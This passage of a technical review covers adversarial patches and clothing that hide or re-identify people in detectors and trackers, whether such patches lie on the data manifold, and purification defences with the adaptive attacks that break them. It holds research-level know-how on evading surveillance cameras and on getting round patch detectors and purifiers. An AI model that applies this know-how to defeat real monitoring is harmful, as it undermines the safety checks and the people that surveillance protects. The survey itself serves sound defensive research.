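The detector found a person standing still in 9 per cent of frames, a person running in 16 per cent and a person walking in 36 per cent. Huang and colleagues attribute the higher rates to moving limbs, which hide parts of the pattern and expose uncovered parts of the body. Walking is presumably the most common case for a surveillance camera. If frames were independent, a miss rate of 64 per cent would give someone walking about a two in a million chance of going undetected for 30 frames.

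The true chance is higher because misses come in runs, but the physical results are averages over frames and don't show how much higher. The best evidence on runs comes from a simulated road junction, where the longest run of misses against YOLOv2 had a median of about 11 frames and a maximum of about 29. At the real camera's 25 frames per second, 11 frames last less than half a second, which is long enough to disturb a tracker but far too short to cross a street.

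Huang and colleagues also measured the longest gap in the output of four trackers, again in digital tests. With DeepSort, which relies on the detector's boxes, the gap grew from 10 frames to 74, about three seconds of video. With ByteTrack, which can also use low-scoring boxes, it grew from 8 to 47. It stayed at 13 with QDTrack, which compares the appearance of objects across frames. With SiamRPN++, which follows a template of the person and needs no detector once the person has been marked, it rose only from 6 to 8. The same clothing can thus seriously disrupt tracking in one surveillance system and barely affect it in another, which is one reason to consider defences that compare frames.

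The clothing also worked better against some newer detectors than others. A version made for YOLOv2 lowered recall to 64 per cent on YOLOv8 and 67 per cent on YOLOv10, but YOLOv12 still found 92 per cent of the people.

### Stealing an identity

An attacker can also break a track while the detector continues to find the person, so counting missed frames would not reveal the failure. Long and colleagues optimised a patch that makes the detector draw an extra box around nearly the same area as the person's box. The extra box can fit the tracker's prediction better than the true one. For example, if the false box overlaps the prediction with an IoU of 0.7 and the true box with 0.6, the tracker may give the person's identity to the false box and treat the person as someone new.

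In digital tests against ByteTrack, the patch by Long and colleagues caused 79.5 per cent of what they defined as the maximum number of identity changes. The cardboard design by Thys and colleagues, which attacks only the detector, caused 7.4 per cent. When Long and colleagues removed the part of the objective that shapes the false box, their patch fell to 7.2 per cent, so this part accounts for nearly all of the effect on identities.

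The physical evidence is thinner, because it consists of demonstrations rather than a count of successes over many trials. The team printed the patch on foam boards 50 cm square and showed that the identity assigned to a person carrying one changed within 30 frames. Plain white and black boards and a board with an ordinary photograph did not have this effect. A board left standing in the scene could also change the identity of someone who walked behind it. The three patches they measured generally worked only within 15 degrees of facing the camera, and only at distances between 0.8 and 4.1 m. A camera on a 5 m pole is more than 4.1 m from most of the people it films.

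### What simulation can settle

Real-world tests are hard to compare because a small change in shadow or camera angle between the clean video and the attacked one can alter the detector's score by itself. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan et al., 2024) avoids this problem by using a driving simulator. It applies 23 published attacks to simulated cars, people and traffic signs, and runs 48 detectors in more than 8,000 evaluations. The main comparison uses 7,200 rendered images per attack, with the same weather, distances and viewing angles for every attack, so that only the pattern changes.

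On average, the attacks lowered a detector's recall by up to 50 per cent for vehicles but by less than 20 per cent for people. Lian and colleagues think this is because many vehicle attacks cover the whole body of the car and account for its three-dimensional shape, whereas most attacks on person detectors use a flat patch. The repeating clothing texture described earlier, which covers much more of the wearer than a patch does, was the most effective against person detectors. Most of the vehicle attacks worked poorly against the newest detectors, and the attacks were generally less effective than in the papers that introduced them.

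This is good evidence that published success rates depend on favourable conditions, but weaker evidence that the newest detectors are safe. The attacks were finished patterns, most of them made for older models, so the comparison mainly measures how well they transfer to other detectors. An attacker who optimises a new pattern against a current detector may do much better.

A simulator can also separate the attack's effect from the detector's ordinary failures. Huang and colleagues used the same framework to test their clothing in different weather. One version succeeded in 42 per cent of images on a sunny day and 79 per cent on a clear night. Much of that increase comes from people whom the detector would have missed anyway, since it missed people without the pattern in 6 per cent of the sunny images and 31 per cent of the night images.

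An attack that works in simulation has to be printed and filmed to find out whether it still works. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, the clothing hid people seen from behind at least 95 per cent of the time. In front of a real camera, its success rate against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 dropped almost to zero at some angles from behind. The two tests varied the angle differently, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a person turning around on a real street may well pass through one of the angles where the clothing almost never worked.

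## Do adversarial patches lie on or off the data manifold?

Seen close up, a smooth surface looks flat. The flat surface that touches the data manifold at an image x is called the tangent space, and it contains the directions in which x can change slightly and remain realistic, such as a small shift of the camera. Any small change δ to the image splits into two parts,

δ = δ_T + δ_N,

where δ_T runs along the manifold and δ_N is perpendicular to it. An on-manifold attack uses only δ_T. Projection onto the manifold removes δ_N and leaves δ_T untouched.

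Suppose all the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane. A classifier computes the score x + 10y and outputs "car" if the score is above 0. The point (1, 0) is a car and scores 1. If an attacker moves it 0.11 below the axis, the score drops to −0.1 and the classifier misses the car. To cause the same error along the axis, the attacker has to move the point by just over 1, for example to (−0.01, 0). Projection onto the axis returns (1, −0.11) to (1, 0), where the classifier labels it correctly, but leaves (−0.01, 0) unchanged.

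Ordinary testing can't reveal the weakness created by the weight of 10 on y, because y is 0 for all the data. But an attacker who looks for the smallest possible change will find it. The shortest path from (1, 0) to the boundary is about 0.0995 long, and it moves 0.0990 perpendicular to the x-axis and only 0.0099 along it.

The move along the axis counts as an attack only if the true label stays the same. If the true boundary of the car class is at 0, the attacker has turned the car into something else and the classifier is right. If the true boundary is at −0.5, every point between −0.5 and 0 is a car that the classifier misses, even without an attacker. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) includes this condition in its definition of an on-manifold adversarial example. The classifier must give the altered image x̃ a wrong label while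 the original label y is still the most probable under the true distribution, so that p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′. A car with a printed sheet on its roof meets the condition on the label, since it is still a car.

### Where ordinary attacks go

To attack along the manifold, Stutz and colleagues needed coordinates on it. They used a decoder, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image, and an encoder, which finds the list for a given image. An ordinary attack changes the pixels, but theirs changes z:

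max L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to |ζ_i| ≤ 0.3 for every i.

The decoder generates the altered image, so the image stays on the manifold to the extent that the decoder has learned the manifold. A separate encoder and decoder were trained for each class to keep the label from changing.

They ran the attack on four datasets of small images. They made one themselves, using the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They knew its manifold exactly because they had generated every image from known settings. For the other three, which contained handwritten characters, pictures of clothes and photographs of faces, they had to learn an approximation of the manifold.

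Stutz and colleagues first ran ordinary attacks on the pixels and looked for the point on the manifold nearest to each attacked image. For the typeface letters, this point was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle, as in the plane. A cruder test on the handwritten characters, which used each image's 50 nearest neighbours to approximate the manifold, gave the same result.

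This looks very encouraging for projection as a defence, but the search on the typeface letters held the correct letter and typeface fixed. A defender doesn't know what the attacked image originally showed, and a search over all letters might settle on the wrong letter.

On-manifold attacks also existed but were much harder to find. They changed the picture's content in ways a person can recognise, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

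The researchers then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As the classifiers made fewer errors on new images, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, the ability to handle ordinary new images. In the plane, more examples of cars between −0.5 and 0 would move the boundary to the right place but would not change the weight on y.

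If printed patches are on-manifold attacks, projection should therefore do little against them, and training on more varied images should help. The experiments don't settle whether printed patches are on-manifold, because they used classifiers, images of at most 56 by 48 pixels, and attacks that spread small changes over the whole image. Most of the on-manifold attacks on faces also looked unrealistic because the decoder for faces was poor.

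### Training against both kinds of attack

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) studied the question with more varied photographs in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*. The manifold of real photographs is unknown, so they trained an image generator on photographs from ten categories and replaced each of 76,680 photographs with the closest image the generator could produce. The replacements therefore lie on a known manifold, the set of images the generator can produce.

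They used these images to compare three kinds of adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks optimised against it during training. One used attacks on the pixels, one used attacks on the generator's input, and one used both by minimising the sum of the two worst-case losses:

min Σ [ max L(f(g(w) + δ), y) + max L(f(g(w + λ)), y) ].

Here g is the generator and w is the input that produces the image. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255 (δ) and each number in w by up to 0.02 (λ). The table shows the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly.

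| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Against pixel attacks | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| Against on-manifold attacks | 78.1 | 0.3 | 27.5 |
| Against both | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

Training against pixel attacks gave little or no protection against on-manifold attacks, and vice versa. Combined training protected against both and also improved accuracy under attacks it had not included. Under an artificial fog attack, for example, accuracy was 31.8 per cent, compared with 19.8 per cent after training on pixel attacks alone. But the classifier with combined training still got only one image in five right under the on-manifold attack. Lin and colleagues explicitly left patch attacks out of their study.

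An attack that relies on a generator is only as realistic as the generator's images. In *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023) avoid this limit by estimating the manifold's tangent directions from the data. They use diffusion maps, which link each image to its near neighbours and recover the manifold's shape from these links. Their attack moves an image in the direction that confuses the classifier and projects it back onto the manifold of its class. They can then describe the change in terms a person understands.

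### Which manifold?

Splitting a change into δ_T and δ_N reliably shows whether it leaves the manifold only when the change is small, and a patch is a large change. If the manifold is a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, the tangent at (1, 0) is vertical. Moving up by 1 from that point is purely tangential, but it ends at (1, 1), about 0.41 outside the circle. Moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1) has equal tangential and perpendicular parts, but it ends on the circle. The test for a patch is therefore whether the finished image lies on the manifold, regardless of the direction of the change.

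Researchers disagree about whether patches lie off the data manifold. Many treat a patch as out of distribution, meaning unlike the images a model normally receives, because its texture differs from that of natural objects. This view appears in the title of *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022). There is good evidence that common patches look unusual. *APRICOT* (2019) trained a detector on photographs with patches pasted in digitally, then tested it on photographs of real printed patches. It concluded that shape, colour and texture give enough cues to find them. In *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), a small classifier trained on 500 patched and 500 clean images could tell the two kinds apart with 90 per cent accuracy.

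Wang and colleagues argue that patches placed on objects resemble on-manifold attacks. They associate off-manifold weakness with irrelevant features, such as the background, and on-manifold weakness with a failure to use relevant features correctly. Their attacker can't alter the whole picture and has to put a smooth, printable sheet on the car. Because a sheet on the roof changes the car's appearance, they group it with on-manifold attacks.

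The argument that a patch is on the manifold because it changes only the object's pixels stretches the definition. Stutz and colleagues count an image as on the manifold if it could come from the data distribution, and changing only the object's pixels doesn't guarantee that. Random noise confined to a car roof, for example, would change only the car and still look unlike anything in the data. The better argument for placing patches on the manifold is that a printed patch is a real object and the camera takes a real photograph of it.

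Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different manifolds. A car with a patterned sheet on its roof is probably on or near the manifold of all natural photographs, since these also show painted vans, posters and printed shirts. Projecting onto this manifold would therefore be unlikely to remove the sheet.

If the data manifold consists of images from one fixed camera, an adversarial patch on a car is almost certainly off it, because no car in the earlier footage had one. But so is a mattress on a roof rack or the first snow of the winter. A projection that removes everything new would remove these too, and it might remove an unfamiliar car along with its patch.

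The detector's features, the numbers its inner layers compute from the image, give a third manifold. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches*, placed many patches at the same position in one photograph and made a two-dimensional map of the resulting features that keeps similar ones close together. Plain grey patches landed next to the unpatched photograph. Nearly all the optimised patches formed separate clusters, which suggests that they produce unusual features. However, distances between clusters on such a map are unreliable, and the map covers only one photograph. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that patches shift a detector's features mainly along the manifold's tangent directions.

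Both findings can be true. If the data fill only the part of the horizontal axis between −2 and 2, the point (50, 0) lies along the tangent direction but is far from all the data. A patch could likewise push familiar features, such as those for edges or colours, to values that no clean image produces. Projection onto the tangent space would then not remove the attack, but a defence that also modelled the normal range of those features could detect it.

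Whether a printed sheet lies on or off the data manifold depends on which manifold is meant. For a defence, the relevant manifold is the one its model has learned, which depends on the training images and how well the model fits them.

### How the signs of a patch can fade

Many defences avoid modelling the whole manifold and look for a signature, a measurable property that separates patches from ordinary image content. One such property is entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values in a region are:

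H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

where p_k is the share of pixels with value k. A region that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit, and a region with 16 equally common values has 4 bits. Bayer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tarchoun and colleagues, which found that patches have a higher average entropy than natural images.

An attacker can lower a patch's entropy by using fewer colours. Four colours limit it to 2 bits, although the restriction may weaken the attack. Leaves and gravel also vary a lot, so a defender who lowers the threshold to catch a plainer patch will flag more of the ordinary scene.

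Sharp gradients between neighbouring pixels are an even weaker sign, because patches made for printing are already smooth. *NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also found that the fine detail in patches designed to look natural resembles that of clean images, and a gradient-based method scored an AP below 7 out of 100 on such patches.

Other defences work inside the detector. Some clip feature vectors with unusually large norms (lengths) so that a small region can't dominate the result. Wang and colleagues regard such changes as fixes for particular models that offer little insight into defending detectors in general. An attacker with the detector's parameters could also penalise large norms in the attack's objective and search for a pattern that hides the object without producing them.

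In *We Can Always Catch You*, Liang, Li and Huang (2021) studied patches that hide people from detectors, using Grad-CAM, which scores how much each part of an image contributes to a given class. The patch's pixels often had the highest scores in favour of the class "person", although they had expected the patch to count against it. They suggest that the patch may confuse the detector by making it respond as if there were extra people in front of the real one.

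Their defence painted grey the 15 per cent of pixels with the highest scores and ran the detector again. Patches had completely hidden a person in 50 images, and after filtering they still did so in only 4. The detector also found the person in all 50 clean images, and the filter took about 85 milliseconds per image.

Liang, Li and Huang then changed the patches to remove the signature. This was difficult because, for about half of a patch's pixels, a change that lowered the Grad-CAM score also made the person easier to detect. They therefore adjusted only the pixels where a change served both aims, or where it affected the Grad-CAM score at least three times as much as it affected detection. They also blurred and darkened the patches to imitate printing. Of the 50 adjusted patches, 28 evaded the filter, and the researchers expected further tuning to produce more successful patches.

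They responded with a check that doesn't depend on the patch's appearance. It runs the detector on a small part of the image and then on larger and larger parts. If the detector finds a person in a small part, it should still find that person as the region grows, so the check reports an attack if the person disappears. It caught 48 of the 50 original patches and 47 of the 50 adjusted ones, with no false alarms in 100 clean images. The result is promising, but the adjusted patches were designed to beat the Grad-CAM filter, not the new check. The check also took about 1.5 seconds per image, during which a camera at 25 frames per second records 37 more frames.

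Reconstruction error comes closest to a direct test of whether a patch lies off the manifold. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. One trained only on ordinary images should rebuild an unfamiliar pattern badly, so the difference between the original and rebuilt images should reveal the patch. This can work well on new scenes: the autoencoder in *AutoDetect* (2025) was trained only on COCO photographs, but the method also separated patched images from clean ones in two other datasets. Several methods for finding defects in factory products did poorly in the same study, and one was no better than guessing.

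Reconstruction error fails to detect a patch if the model can rebuild it accurately. This may happen because the model is powerful enough to reproduce patterns that were not in its training data, or because the attacker chose a pattern that resembles the training data.

### Patches from an image generator

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, searched for patches among the outputs of an image generator trained on ImageNet photographs and set to produce dogs. They changed the 120 numbers z that the generator turns into a picture, rather than the patch's pixels, and kept the changes that lowered the detector's score for people. This is the same idea as the on-manifold attack on letters and faces, except that the generator produces only the patch, not the entire photograph.

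A defence that projected the patch onto the outputs of the same generator would return it unchanged. The whole frame may still lie off the data manifold, because a large picture of a dog on someone's chest may be a natural photograph in itself but unlike anything a particular camera has recorded.

The researchers limited each number in the generator's input, z, to between −τ and τ, because the generator produces its most realistic pictures when these numbers are near zero. They usually set τ to 50. During training, such generators typically receive numbers from a standard normal distribution, which almost never fall outside −4 to 4, so a limit of 50 alone doesn't guarantee a realistic picture. In a survey of 24 people, 67 per cent judged one generated patch natural and 75 per cent judged another so, compared with 8 per cent for a patch made with Thys and colleagues' method. In a second survey,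 100 per cent judged a real photograph of a dog natural, and 62.5 per cent judged a generated patch natural.

The natural appearance weakened the attack. With AP on the clean photographs set to 100, the best dog patch lowered the AP of a small version of YOLOv4 to 8.7, while the cardboard design lowered it to 3.3. On Faster R-CNN the best results were 42.5 and 39.4, and a plain grey patch gave 61.5. Ten people ranked five patches made with different limits on z, and the patches they found more natural were less effective. Hu, Kung and colleagues suggest that detectors have already learned to ignore most natural variation.

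The dog patches also worked poorly when the view changed. When the team applied rotation, shifts, creases, blur and partial covering together, AP was 60.4 even for a patch optimised under all of these changes. They suspect that the generator can't produce a picture that works under so many conditions. An attacker limited to realistic pictures has fewer patterns to choose from, which may be a bigger obstacle when the camera sees its targets from many angles than when it always looks down on the same road.

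They nevertheless printed a patch on a shirt and filmed it from about two metres. The detector found the wearer 24 per cent of the time in a laboratory and 43 to 44 per cent of the time outdoors, and it always found a person in an ordinary shirt beside them. A patch can therefore look fairly natural and still hide someone at close range, so the attack doesn't require an unnatural texture.

### A family of their own

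Patches may also lie on a low-dimensional manifold of their own, separate from that of natural images. To test this, Bayer and colleagues made 375 patches for a small version of YOLOv7, using five combinations of optimisation settings. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds a few basic patterns E_j whose weighted sums approximate all the patches:

P̂ = Σ λ_j E_j.

With 64 basic patterns, 64 weights λ_j describe each patch. The team also trained an autoencoder to describe each patch with only two numbers. If the patches had nothing in common, the versions rebuilt from those two numbers should have been about as harmless as a grey square.

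| Patch on each person | Mean AP |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| Plain grey | 0.84 |
| Original patches | 0.57 |
| Rebuilt from 64 basic patterns | 0.70 |
| Rebuilt by the autoencoder from two numbers | 0.73 |

The original patches lowered mean AP by 0.27 more than grey squares did. The PCA versions kept about half of this extra effect, and the autoencoder versions about 40 per cent. Bayer and the same colleagues (2025) later added two methods designed for curved manifolds, and neither did better than PCA.

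This is good evidence that these patches share a simple structure, but the family may be narrower than it looks, because all 375 patches targeted the same detector with the same photographs, and patches made with the same settings tended to cluster together. Details outside the simple description also matter, since half of the effect is missing without them. A generated image of a dog could lie well outside this family and still fool the detector.

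A defender can use such a family for training. Bayer and colleagues trained new detectors on photographs in which some of the people carried a patch. A detector trained without patches had a mean AP of 0.95 on clean photographs and 0.84 under the original patches. When a quarter of the people in the training photographs carried one of ten patches, mean AP was 0.84 on clean photographs and 0.95 under attack, so the detector did better when people carried a patch than when they didn't. The researchers think it had learned to use the patches to locate people. When only 5 per cent of the people in the training photographs carried a patch, mean AP was 0.94 on clean photographs and 0.95 under attack.

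Training on patches sampled from the learned family worked hardly better than training on a few of the original patches. The test patches also came from the same 375 patches, which the team had optimised against the old detector, so the results don't show how well the new detectors would withstand a patch optimised against them.

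## How is an image projected onto the manifold, and does that undo an attack?

The data manifold has no formula, so a defender usually uses a generative model in its place, a network that learns from examples to produce similar images. The defender treats the images the model can produce as the manifold and runs every input through the model before classifying it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* that this requires no retraining of the classifier and no assumptions about the attack.

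### Encoding and decoding

An autoencoder can defend a classifier if the classifier receives the rebuilt image x̂ instead of the original x:

x̂ = dec(enc(x)).

Training on clean images minimises the difference between x and x̂. The short code between the encoder and the decoder can't hold every detail, so the network keeps what is common in its training images, and the defender hopes that the attack is among the details it loses. MagNet, a 2017 defence that Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) describe in *Defense-GAN*, works this way. It can also train several autoencoders and pick one at random when an image arrives.

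A defender can also show the network attacked images during training. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, used a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden squares of a picture from the visible ones. They added a penalty

‖x − P(x_a)‖₁,

where x_a is the attacked version of x, P is the purifier and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. The penalty directly rewards the network for restoring the clean image.

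An autoencoder is fast because the image passes through it only once. But it only approximates a projection, since neither its structure nor its training guarantees that the output is the closest image to the input among those the decoder can produce.

### Searching for the closest image

Defense-GAN looks for that closest image explicitly. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator G learns to turn a short list of numbers z into an image while a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones. For each input x, the defence solves

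min ‖G(z) − x‖² over z

and gives the classifier G(z) instead of x.

The search starts from a random z. The program calculates a small change to z that would bring G(z) closer to x, applies it, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. Suppose the generator takes one number and produces an image with two pixels, (z, 2z), and the input is (1, 3). Starting from z = 0 with a suitable step size, the search moves to 0.7, 1.05 and 1.225, and settles at 1.4. The projected image is (1.4, 2.8), the closest one to (1, 3) that this generator can make.

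A real generator is much less regular, and the search can get stuck at an image that is closer to x than its neighbours but isn't the closest overall. Samangouei and colleagues therefore repeat the search from several random starting points. They also show that a perfectly trained generator would return clean images almost unchanged. However, they tested the defence only on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes, which are far easier to generate than street scenes.

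They say one advantage of the search is that an attacker will find it difficult to calculate gradients through it. A gradient measures how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and most attacks rely on it. However, a successful attack may still exist even when gradients are hard to calculate.

### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from images. To generate a picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, uses only the last part of this process. It first mixes the attacked image with random noise ε:

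x_t = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · ε.

The number α is 1 when there is no noise and approaches 0 as the image becomes pure noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the result goes to the classifier. The noise is meant to drown out the attack, so that the model, trained only on clean images, rebuilds the picture without it.

With α = 0.9, roughly DiffPure's setting for small photographs, each pixel value is multiplied by 0.95 and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, an attack that changes each value by 8 steps out of 255 moves it by 0.06, so the noise is about five times as large as the attack.

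But the attack is a pattern across the whole image, and the noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel, mostly cancels out along any one pattern. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and an attack that uses its full limit in each of them moves the image about ten times as far in its own direction as the noise typically does. This noise therefore makes the attack hard to see in any one pixel without erasing the pattern.

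Nie and colleagues prove that noisy attacked images and noisy clean images become statistically more alike as the noise increases. They also prove a limit on how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂,

where ε_a is the attack, γ grows with the amount of noise, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on that amount. This limit is lowest with no noise at all, when it equals the size of the attack. The theorem therefore caps the damage that purification can do, but it doesn't show that the purified image is closer to the clean one than the attacked image was.

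### Too little noise or too much

The attack survives if too little noise is added, but too much noise removes so much of the original picture that the model may generate a different object. Purifiers usually add noise for only 7.5 to 15 per cent of the steps in the full diffusion process, according to *LightPure* (2024). In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that as they increased the number of noise steps, accuracy under attack kept rising while accuracy on clean images kept falling.

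Even the usual amount of noise makes a classifier less accurate on clean images. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on clean images fell from 95.8 per cent without a defence to 90.0 per cent with DiffPure. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 80.7 to 61.7 per cent, presumably because similar classes differ in details that the noise destroys.

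*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) tries to reduce the trade-off by purifying the image in several rounds and guiding the model towards the input while it removes the noise. Later rounds can remove what earlier ones missed. The guidance helps preserve the object, but if the input has been attacked, it also steers the model towards the attack.

### How a defence can hide its weaknesses

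Suppose a purifier rounds every pixel value to one decimal place. It turns both 0.43 and 0.44 into 0.4, so a tiny change to the input has no effect and the gradient is zero. The gradient therefore doesn't show an attacker how to change the image, even though raising either value to 0.46 would change the output to 0.5. Researchers call this gradient masking, which means the defence makes successful attacks hard to find without removing them.

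In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published a way around it, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real purifier but calculates the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. This often works because a good purifier changes an image only slightly. If the purifier changes the image more, the attacker can train a second network to imitate it and use that network's gradients. Li and colleagues report that attackers can evade most early defences by adapting the attack to the defence.

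Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, show how large the effect can be. They placed a learned compression network, which encodes and decodes an image much like an autoencoder, in front of a classifier for ImageNet photographs. Without an attack, the classifier was right 78.7 per cent of the time. An attack that ignored the compression network lowered this to 27.2 per cent, but an attack that used the network's true gradients did not lower it at all. An attacker doing worse by knowing more is a clear warning sign. BPDA then lowered accuracy to 3.2 per cent, and the version with an imitation network to 0.02 per cent.

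### DiffPure's 70.64 per cent

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against attackers who could calculate gradients through the whole defence. They reported 70.64 per cent robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. This appeared to beat adversarial training, the strongest alternative at the time.

Later tests of the same defence gave much lower figures. Li and colleagues compared several attacks on it, using a slightly different figure for the original test.

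| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.4 |
| Nie and colleagues' original attack | 71.3 |
| Lee and Kim's attack | 51.1 |
| Li and colleagues' attack | 45.8 |

Lee and Kim introduced their attack in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), where their own estimate for DiffPure was 46.84 per cent. The strongest attack in the table took 200 steps and averaged the gradient over 20 random draws of noise at each step. Doubling either number changed the result by less than half a percentage point, so this kind of attack had probably reached its limit. BPDA did worst because a diffusion purifier changes the image too much for the attacker to treat it as unchanged.

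One flaw in the original test was how it calculated gradients. Storing every intermediate result of the diffusion process takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs these results by solving a second equation. The method is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on a numerical solver that can be inaccurate. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) notes that the method tends to overestimate robustness.

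### Randomness and long computation

DiffPure draws new noise every time it runs, so an attacker who optimises against one draw will face another. Attackers typically respond by averaging over many draws of noise. This is a use of expectation over transformation, the same method that makes printed patterns work from many angles.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, argue that averaging isn't enough. Attacks on the same images under two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08, where 1 would mean identical directions. Averaging raised the correlation with the best attack for a given draw to just 0.17. When the attacker knew the exact noise the purifier would use, robust accuracy fell from 71.9 to 23.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and, with a limit of 4 steps instead of 8, from 63.7 to 29.5 per cent on ImageNet. They also cite another study that found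 16.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 under similar conditions.

A real attacker usually can't predict random noise, so 23.7 per cent is too pessimistic as a forecast. It measures the protection the purifier gives without randomness. Randomness adds protection as long as the noise stays secret, but how much depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a purified image has an 80 per cent chance of a correct label on each run, the chance that ten runs are all correct is 0.8 to the power 10, or 11 per cent.

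Purifiers that run many steps are also hard to test, because a proper attack on them takes so much computation. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that tracking gradients through only five denoising steps can take up to 25 gigabytes of memory. Gradients can also shrink to nothing or grow out of control over many steps. Testers often attack a shorter version of the purifier instead, as *NADD* (2026) does where full gradients are infeasible to compute. If such an attack fails, the defence may be strong or the approximation may be poor.

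Räber and colleagues spent about 2,000 hours of processor time training a network to imitate a diffusion purifier, but the resulting attack left accuracy at 69 per cent, compared with 68 per cent on clean images. They rightly treated this as a failed attack rather than as evidence that the defence works.

Using more denoising steps seems to add little protection. Li and colleagues tested DiffPure with a sampler that adds no randomness while removing the noise, and robust accuracy was 41.2 per cent with 100 steps and 41.4 per cent with one.

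### Attackers who know the defence

Collaert and colleagues proposed a purifier of their own and tested it alongside four diffusion purifiers. FlowPure learns a direct route from attacked images to clean ones. During training, it receives a point on the straight line between an attacked image x₀ and its clean version x₁,

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁,

and learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀. To purify an image, it follows the predicted direction in small steps. The team also built a version that starts from random noise instead of known attacks, so it works more like DiffPure.

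The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labelled correctly. The informed attacker has the parameters of both the purifier and the classifier. In the last column, an attacked image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly in all ten runs.

| Purifier | No attack | Attacker unaware of purifier | Informed attacker | Informed attacker, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
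| None | 95.8 | 0.0 | – | – |
| DiffPure | 90.0 | 89.1 | 40.6 | 17.7 |
| Guided diffusion | 92.4 | 91.5 | 33.8 | 14.9 |
| FlowPure, trained on the attack | 96.0 | 92.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| FlowPure, random noise | 89.6 | 88.8 | 43.1 | 21.9 |

Purifiers raise accuracy from almost zero to about 90 per cent when the attacker doesn't know about them. The version of FlowPure trained on the attack doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images, but it offers almost no protection against an attacker who knows about it.

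The best average against informed attackers was 43.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 16.1 per cent on CIFAR-100. Collaert and colleagues conclude that none of the purifiers is practical in this setting. The result again depends on the choice of attack. BPDA left the noise-based version of FlowPure at 74.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, so a tester who used only BPDA would have reached the opposite conclusion.

Räber and colleagues also attacked a diffusion purifier, shortened to nine steps so that they could calculate its full gradient. They started with 64 ImageNet photographs that the defended classifier labelled correctly and ran the attack for 100 steps. Average accuracy over the second half of the attack was 28.1 per cent, and only 9 of the 64 photographs (14.1 per cent) kept their correct label at every step.

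The test behind the 14.1 per cent figure is stricter than it looks. The purifier is random, so a photograph with a 95 per cent chance of a correct label each time has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing 100 checks. The average of 28.1 per cent is a better guide to a single attempt. The sample is also small, because the experiment took two days on two powerful processors.

Their other results are more encouraging for projection. They compared compression networks that can produce either blurrier or more realistic reconstructions. With one such network, accuracy under the strongest attack was 21.2 per cent in the realistic setting and 8.6 per cent in the blurrier one. Part of the gap arises because the realistic setting was also more accurate on clean images, at 61.7 per cent compared with 46.0 per cent, but it kept a larger share of that accuracy under attack. These networks contain no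 randomness, so random noise can't explain the difference. Räber and colleagues conclude that keeping the output close to natural images provides some genuine robustness.

This robustness is still weaker than what good adversarial training provides. In the same study, eleven leading adversarially trained classifiers scored between 39 and 51 per cent under attack. Adding the realistic compression network lowered the accuracy of all eleven.

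### How much does the attacker need to know?

Collaert and colleagues argue that researchers should concentrate on attackers who don't know about the purifier, since few real attackers will have its parameters. But an attacker can guess that a purifier is in use without knowing which one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested this case by optimising attacks against a public diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then using them on eight other purifiers.

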